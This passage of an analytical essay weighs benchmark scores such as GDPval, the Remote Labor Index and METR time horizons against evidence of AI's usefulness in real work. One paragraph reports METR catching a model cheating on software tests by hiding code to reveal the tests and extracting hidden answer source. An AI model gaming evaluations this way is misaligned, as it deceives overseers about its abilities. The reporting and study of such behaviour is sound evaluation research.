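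Newer models do better but still fail on most projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model so far, completed 38 of 240 projects (15.8%). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an early figure of 16.1%, based on 218 of those projects. The published results do not yet include GPT-6 Astra or the Claude models that followed Fable 5.

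AI systems look far more capable on *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Experts then compared the AI's output with a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, concluded that the best models were approaching experts' quality. By February 2026, the experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's output in 60% of comparisons and rated another 14% as ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. The standard GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

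Brand and Burnham compared the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 real projects | 1,320 written by experts | 480 written by experts |
| Usual output | Images, video, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
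| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files too |
| Judges | People | People | An AI model |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The kind of output required probably explains most of the difference between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. AI models are better with text than with images, sound and 3D shapes, and the index mostly contains projects that people can judge by looking or listening. It excludes some work at which AI may do better, such as server-side programming. The agents also had to use free substitutes for professional software such as Photoshop. A low score on the index is therefore weak evidence about accountancy or legal research.

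The length of a project seems to matter less than the table suggests. Among projects in the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on those that had taken people longer. The models could finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

GDPval overstates how well AI does real work because its tasks are fully specified. The instructions contain everything the worker needs, so nobody has to ask the client what they meant. About 5% of the tasks have also become easier because they are set at a date that has since passed. For example, a model asked to predict the energy market for early 2025 can now look up what happened. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores on all three tests to go with more useful AI, but they don't think even a near-perfect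 score would show that AI could take over a whole job. Each task is a separate assignment, whereas an employee also has to know the company's policies and decide what needs doing.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tasks that the organisation does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the models earned 65% of the available marks on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the successors of those two, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The last result comes from one small organisation that marked its own test.

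### Research questions without a published answer

Agents can now do nearly all the engineering in an AI research project and still produce a bad paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how far the personas that language models adopt can be controlled. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, and access to specialist chips and the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

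The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had read the literature, repaired faulty machines and run hundreds of experiments without help. They also began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, saw them fail and concluded that no such method would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

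A human researcher might also have failed in six days, since the authors had spent months on these questions. But both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of time doesn't explain the result. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own harness, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because ordinary peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

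Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators forecast the results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept", so the rejections were no surprise. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical problems wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The forecasts were roughly accurate about the agents' research judgement but too pessimistic about their engineering.

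### Why good scores and good work come apart

A test can only check requirements that somebody has turned into a marking rule. The maintainers of a software project also want clear code, documentation and a style that matches the rest of the project, partly because they will have to fix the code years later. Much of this is obvious to an experienced contributor but missing from the task description. In METR's small study, submissions that passed the tests fell short on these points almost as often as submissions that failed them.

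Training may widen the gap, because developers increasingly reward models for answers that a program can check. METR suggests that this would make models better at checkable tasks than at others, and that raising scores this way might not make people more productive. The gap would shrink if developers could use AI models to judge the qualities that programs cannot check.

AI judges have so far been too lenient. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on earlier models, but its verdicts on two newer models were badly wrong.

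| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, but it missed faults that a client would find by opening the files. For a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own 3D model. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see that the design was crude and unfinished. Checking the work requires the same skill with professional software that the AI models lack when doing it.

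The research agents received better criticism but didn't benefit from it. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the reviews listed the fatal problems among many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Over several days, the agents also lost track of their instructions, and both final papers exceeded the conference page limit they had been told to observe. These failures come from managing a long project, so a benchmark of short, separate questions would not reveal them.

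### Is reliability improving too slowly?

An average score also doesn't show how dependable a system is. A score of 60% could mean that a system always solves the same six tasks in ten, or that it has a 60% chance of solving any given task. If someone runs each task five times, the first system will succeed every time on 60% of the tasks and the second on only about 8% (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). The first is much more useful because people can learn which tasks to give it, whereas somebody has to check every result from the second.

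Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the NeurIPS experiment, argue that reliability is improving more slowly than average accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they tested 14 models on two agent benchmarks. They measured whether a model gives the same result on repeated runs, copes with small changes to the task and fails in predictable ways, and how much harm its errors do. They found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. If they are right, this is the best support in this area for people who expected slow progress.

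The argument explains why a company might hesitate to use a system that is usually right, which average scores cannot explain. But slow progress on these measures need not mean slow progress at work. Consider a job of twenty steps in which any mistake ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will complete the job correctly only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so 82% of the time. Progress at work could therefore be slow for a long time and then very fast.

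Developers can also make a system more dependable without making the underlying model more consistent. For the latest Remote Labor Index results, a second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this improved the results. The reliability study used two benchmarks, so it cannot establish how fast reliability is improving in offices, which would require measuring office work at different dates.

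### Is work improving more slowly than the scores?

METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools and found that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

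The true saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

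METR concludes that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) goes further, saying the data suggest that recent models speed programmers up materially. The more cautious reading fits the numbers better. Even so, a measured 19% slowdown became a probable speedup within about a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that usefulness stayed flat while scores rose.

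The study of patches is the only one here that tracked an automatic score and human judgement on the same work. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the automatic score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the score. The study is often cited as evidence that acceptance is rising more slowly than the score, but METR treats the result as weak evidence.

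Measuring the difference in points also makes the lag look worse. If maintainers always rejected half of the patches that pass, acceptance would rise by half as many points a year as the score, even though the models' relative weakness had not changed. Working back from METR's figures with and without the 68% correction gives an automatic score that averaged about 57% and rose by about 28 points a year, and a corrected acceptance rate that averaged about 33% and rose by about 18. In proportion to its average, acceptance rose slightly faster than the score. The study covers five models over fifteen months, so the safest reading is that it found a large gap between the score and the acceptance rate, but no clear difference in how fast they grew.

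The best result on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. The odds of acceptable work therefore rose about sevenfold. That monthly rate is about the same as for the rise on MATH that forecasters in 2021 underestimated.

Some of this rise came from better conditions rather than better models. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The latest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and the critic described above. If the older models would have done better under these conditions, the launch figure understated their ability and the rise overstates progress. Fable 5 also had $150 to spend on each project, while the other new models had $50, because it costs more to run. Nobody has published results for the old models in the new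 setup, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Other measurements also show improvement, though each has a weakness.

| Work | Change over time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Roughly steady rise up to late 2025 | Tidy, self-contained tasks |
| APEX-Agents (Brand and Burnham; Mercor) | 30% in February 2026, later 75.5% | New version of the test, marked by AI |
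| Epoch AI's own tasks (Hong and colleagues) | Failed every task in February 2026, earned 65% of marks by October | Different tasks and partial credit |

The later APEX-Agents score comes from *APEX Benchmarks*, a leaderboard run by the test's maker, Mercor, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 is in first place. The tasks in the earlier version were all public, so later models may have trained on them. But APEX-Agents is also the test that mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones, and if at least half of the rise reflects better ability, that kind of clutter has not held the models back for long.

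*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, is the broadest study of change. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 tasks drawn from the US government's list of occupations. Mertens and colleagues found that AI was improving gradually across most of the tasks at once. They saw little sign of ability jumping on a few tasks at a time and staying flat elsewhere, as it should if developers were simply teaching models one popular skill after another. They only included tasks that a language model could attempt in writing, so the result doesn't cover design work or the parts of a job that involve other people.

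Someone who still expects slow progress can argue that all of these tasks come with clear instructions, and that the hard part of a job is deciding what to do. The NeurIPS experiment tested that ability most directly, and the agents failed. But it measured them at a single point in time, with a model Anthropic has since replaced. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models and more papers, which would give the first measurement of how quickly research judgement is improving.

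## Does the growing length of tasks AI can finish answer the objection?

Most studies of real work cover a year or two at most, which is too short to establish a trend, but METR's series on task length goes back to 2019. It estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and the estimate has risen from two seconds to at least 16 hours. People who think forecasters underestimated capability cite this rise against the objection that high benchmark scores don't reflect real ability. The rise is strong evidence that ability at software tasks grew fast, but much weaker evidence of how much real work AI can do. METR's tasks are also now too easy to measure the best models of 2026 well.

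### How METR measures a time horizon

A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with a set of 170 tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a programmer a few seconds. Others, such as writing a program to convert data from one format to another, take about an hour, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

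Kwa and colleagues hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so one slow worker has less effect on it than on an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because nobody had timed them.

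They then ran each AI system about eight times on every task, recorded each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*.

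Suppose an invented system attempts five tasks, 20 times each.

| Time a person needs | Successes in 20 runs | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 10 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 6% |

A curve with *h* at one hour and *β* at 1 fits these results closely. With that slope, the odds of success are *h* divided by *t*, so a 15-minute task has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The system's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. A later system with the same slope and a four-hour 50% horizon, which is two doublings longer, would complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time.

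Real systems show a similar gap between the two horizons, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, the 80% horizon would be only about three times shorter. The wider gap suggests that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. For example, METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

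A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the system works. When agents complete a task, they usually finish several times faster than a person would.

### Why people offer this as a reply

A long task requires a system to keep going through many steps, unlike a contest problem with a one-line answer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that agents often fail because they cannot string actions together, more than because they lack the skill for any one step. Kwa and colleagues saw this ability improve when they read samples of failed runs. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although it was failing at harder tasks. METR also does not count a set of short problems as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still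 count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one.

A time horizon is also measured in a unit that means something outside the test. An hour of a programmer's time can be converted into an amount of work, whereas a score of 50% on MATH can't. A horizon also has no maximum, so it can keep doubling as long as someone supplies longer tasks, while a benchmark score stops being informative as it nears 100%.

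Leaks are less of a worry here than for MATH, because METR keeps some of its tasks private and runs them only through companies that agree not to retain the data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the fitted curves do not use release dates, so the exponential rise comes from the data rather than the method.

### From minutes to more than a working day

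| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The table's figures for GPT-2 and o3 come from the original set of tasks. Its figures for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, on which METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January 2026. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

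The individual estimates are uncertain, and the recent ones are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether such a jump is real or due to chance.

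The rate of growth is more certain than any one model's horizon. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would come out too long, but the growth from one model to the next would look much the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested a related weakness, which is that METR treats human completion times as exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between workers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

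The rate depends on which years one counts. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. The January 2026 revision gave 196 days for the whole period but only 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). On the institute's own cybersecurity tasks, the newest models exceeded the earlier trend. These results from a second team give the rise some support, though they come from a field close to the one METR already covers.

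AI progress outpaced even METR's original trend. If o3's horizon had doubled every 207 days, the best system a year later would have had a horizon of about six hours, but METR measured at least 16 hours. The two estimates come from different sets of tasks, but that probably doesn't explain most of the difference, since estimates from the new tasks generally fell within the old confidence intervals. A forecaster who dismissed benchmark scores and relied on task length instead would still have underestimated the next year's progress.

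### It is still a benchmark

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such contrived tasks provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own list of differences from real work: the tasks involve no colleagues or competitors, seldom require a worker to conserve limited resources, and rarely include penalties for mistakes. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result, as they did when software maintainers reviewed code that had passed its tests.

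Horizons measured on automatically marked tasks could also grow faster than ability at other work, because developers increasingly train models on answers that a program can check.

Kwa and colleagues looked for signs that AI systems improve more slowly on untidy tasks. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of untidiness, including novelty, limited resources and surroundings that change while the system is working. Systems did worse on the untidier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both and showed no plateau on the untidy half. This is useful evidence against slower progress on untidy work, but it covers a narrow range. A program scored even the untidiest of these tasks, and Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out much slower progress on the work required to automate a software engineer's job.

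"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also applies its method to SWE-bench Verified and finds an even faster doubling time of around 70 days. That figure probably exaggerates the growth. Engineers estimated how long the tasks would take someone familiar with the code, and they underestimated the easiest tasks the most, which made the time horizons of the weaker, earlier models look too short.

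METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies a version of the method to existing tests of other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the data were often poorer than METR's own. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The 16-hour horizon for Mythos Preview therefore can't be assumed to apply to law or design.

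Even within software, a task's measured length depends on whom METR timed. It timed people new to each project, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that took a contractor an hour might therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. The AI systems succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, which was less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

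Witkin also calls the people METR timed a small and biased sample. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest workers, though he couldn't test this with the public data. Such a bias would make long tasks look shorter than they are and hide some of the recent growth, so correcting it would strengthen the case that progress was fast. He also found that allowing for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28–47%.

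Equal multiples of time also don't require equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises almost steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise after GPT-4 thus took a smaller gain in ability than it seemed to. But by Lee's account o1 had already reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and the four and a half doublings from there to 16 hours are all above the range where difficulty hardly changes.

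Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If he is right, an exponential rise in task length can't show that ability is rising exponentially, but it can still show that forecasters underestimated how soon AI would complete tasks of a given length, because that comparison doesn't require such units.

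### The supply of long tasks runs out

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR can only measure one if it has tasks that the system fails. By February 2026 METR described its enlarged task set as nearly saturated. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. The result of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is therefore close to the highest this set could have shown for any model. The lengths of the long tasks are also the least certain. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January revision had times from people who completed them, so METR relied on estimates for the rest.

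Cheating can also make a model's time horizon unreliable. In June 2026, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same harness (METR, 2026). Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the task's rules instead of solving the problem. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. METR considers none of these figures reliable. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

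METR has since relied more on other tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five difficult tasks, including a dataset of conceptual arguments and a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

METR also used the speedrun to test an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, a very uncertain estimate, and that six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. On larger budgets, people achieved more than the models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no gain beyond random variation, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The newer models were therefore better at open-ended engineering, but they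 had improved from a level far below what a time horizon of many hours might suggest.

In November, METR published a longer assessment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with the failure of research judgement in the NeurIPS experiment, but they too come from a single date.

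### How much would a constant gap delay the trend?

Suppose that AI's horizon at real work is always a fixed fraction of the horizon METR measures. Call the fraction 1/*k*. When METR measures ten hours and *k* is 10, AI can complete one-hour tasks at work. Its horizon there reaches ten hours when METR's figure reaches 100. METR's figure has to double log₂(*k*) more times to get there, so

delay = log₂(*k*) × doubling time

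With *k* at 10, log₂(10) is about 3.3, and a doubling time of four months gives a delay of about 13 months.

| Measured horizon divided by real one (*k*) | Extra doublings | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 40 months | 70 months |

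The delay is short because the growth is exponential. Kwa and colleagues reason the same way when they say that even if their measurements are wrong by a factor of ten, the trend still leads within a decade to agents that can do much of the software work that takes people days or weeks. Their central estimate for a horizon of one working month was mid-2029. At their seven-month doubling time, a tenfold gap would move it to about mid-2031.

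A constant gap therefore can't justify a forecast that AI will need decades, unless the gap is enormous or the trend slows. It can justify a forecast only a year or two later than the measured trend, which matters for questions with a fixed date. Someone who predicted in 2025 that AI would not do a full day's professional work in 2026 could have been right about real work even though METR's figure passed eight hours.

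A widening gap slows growth instead of just delaying it. If METR's figure doubles every four months and the gap, *k*, doubles every twelve, the real horizon doubles every six months, because three doublings a year minus one leaves two. If *k* also doubles every four months, the real horizon doesn't grow at all.

### Is the gap widening?

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks AI agents can finish in real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about their own researchers' use of agents to estimate the 80% horizon, the length of task on which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and he puts the horizons expected from benchmarks 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. If horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold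 gap would mean that real work trails benchmarks by about 20 months. But Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict, so the gap widened.

Naam's comparison is weaker because it uses benchmark horizons that METR hasn't measured. He infers them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point increase. That rule comes from older models, so some of the gap could come from applying it to newer models that it doesn't fit. The highest 80% horizon METR had measured by May was 3 hours 6 minutes, about twelve times the 16-minute figure, though the two figures come from different companies' models at different dates.

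OpenAI's own figures look more encouraging. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can use METR's curve to convert these rates into rough time horizons if we assume that every task in a group has the group's middle length on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.

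| OpenAI research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two rows support opposite conclusions. At 50% success, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew nearly as fast as the benchmark trend, as it would if the gap were constant. At 80%, it hardly grew, as Naam says. Both can be true because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The calculation uses two groups of tasks and extends the curve well below two hours to find the 80% horizon, so the estimates of 13 and 16 minutes are especially uncertain. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted for faulty tools and poorly described tasks.

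Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, had already objected to the attention 50% horizons get, because a system that fails half the time is not reliable. If slow growth in the 80% horizon holds up, it would be a good argument for people who expected AI to take a long time to become able to work without supervision. On METR's tasks, however, Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at both levels, 204 days for 80% and 207 for 50%. Either real research differs from the tests in this respect, or OpenAI's data don't show all of the improvement.

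The second possibility is realistic because the tasks in OpenAI's data can change from month to month. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks of the same length, which would lower the success rate. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models, so a modest shift from monitoring to programming could cancel out months of real improvement. For now, the evidence for a widening gap comes from one company over a few months and depends on the success rate one chooses.

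### How well did forecasters predict the time horizon?

Forecasters have also tended to underestimate the length of tasks AI can finish. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

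On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median for December and was within half an hour of the other two medians. Without the full range of forecasts, these medians can't show how surprised the panel should have been. METR also says a long time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it, so some panelists may have been predicting a result that already existed, as had happened with Minerva and GPT-4.

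The panel seems to have relied on the older, slower trend. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is the rate Kwa and colleagues had found for 2019 to 2025. A doubling time of four months would have given about 6.4 hours. By then METR had published evidence of faster growth, though Lee and others had warned that the newest estimates were noisy.

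In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisits a similar forecast she made in January for the 50% horizon, when the record was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. Her complaint was about the pace, since 12 hours was still below her 20th percentile. Because of METR's 16-hour limit, its existing tasks also could not have settled whether 24 hours was too low.

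LEAP's longer-range forecasts imply a much sharper slowdown. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Eight hours is 2.4 doublings from the 1.5 hours on record when the survey opened, so even the old seven-month trend would reach it in the second half of 2027. Together, the experts' medians imply that the horizon would double about every seven months until the end of 2026 and then take roughly three years to double once more.

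## What does the use of AI in companies and research show?

A time horizon, like any benchmark score, measures how well AI does on tasks that researchers chose for a test. Companies and mathematicians now use AI enough that we can also see how it does on work people wanted done anyway. At one software company AI writes most of the code changes, and AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. But when programmers use AI, the amount of code they write increases far more than the number of products they publish.

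### What deployment can prove

An AI system that does something outside a test has the ability to do it. In 2026, for example, AI agents entered the computer systems of several real organisations, which a flaw in a benchmark can't explain. A single success doesn't show how often the system would succeed again or how much that would cost, so the failures matter too.

Slow adoption is weak evidence of low capability. If a hospital doesn't use AI to read scans, the AI may read them badly, but the hospital may instead lack the money or legal permission, or its doctors may not trust the results.

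Revenue is harder to interpret, because customers pay for what they expect from AI as well as for what they get. If a firm buys AI tools for a year, finds them useless and cancels, that year of sales still counts as revenue. Revenue can also grow because more customers sign up, even if the systems have not improved, and it does not reflect abilities that companies have not yet put on sale.

### Revenue and adoption

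OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, but investors expect far more. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly hopes for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, about 46 times the three companies' combined revenue. That valuation would mostly reflect hopes about future sales, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

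Effects on the profits of companies that use AI are harder to find. McKinsey's 2026 survey found more firms scaling up AI agents than a year earlier, but no rise in the share that reported any effect on earnings. Profits are an imprecise measure of AI capability, though, because a firm can use AI well and pass the savings on to its customers.

Estimates of how much programmers use AI depend on the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found visible traces of AI in only 17% of recent pull requests (proposed code changes) in the open projects of 224 organisations that develop AI. This is probably an undercount, since developers often submit AI-written code under their own names.

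AI can also write a large share of the code without raising output much. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' output by only 3.6%. AI laboratories' announcements about how much of their own code AI writes therefore don't show how much it has raised their output, and outsiders can't check them.

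### A company that set out to double its output

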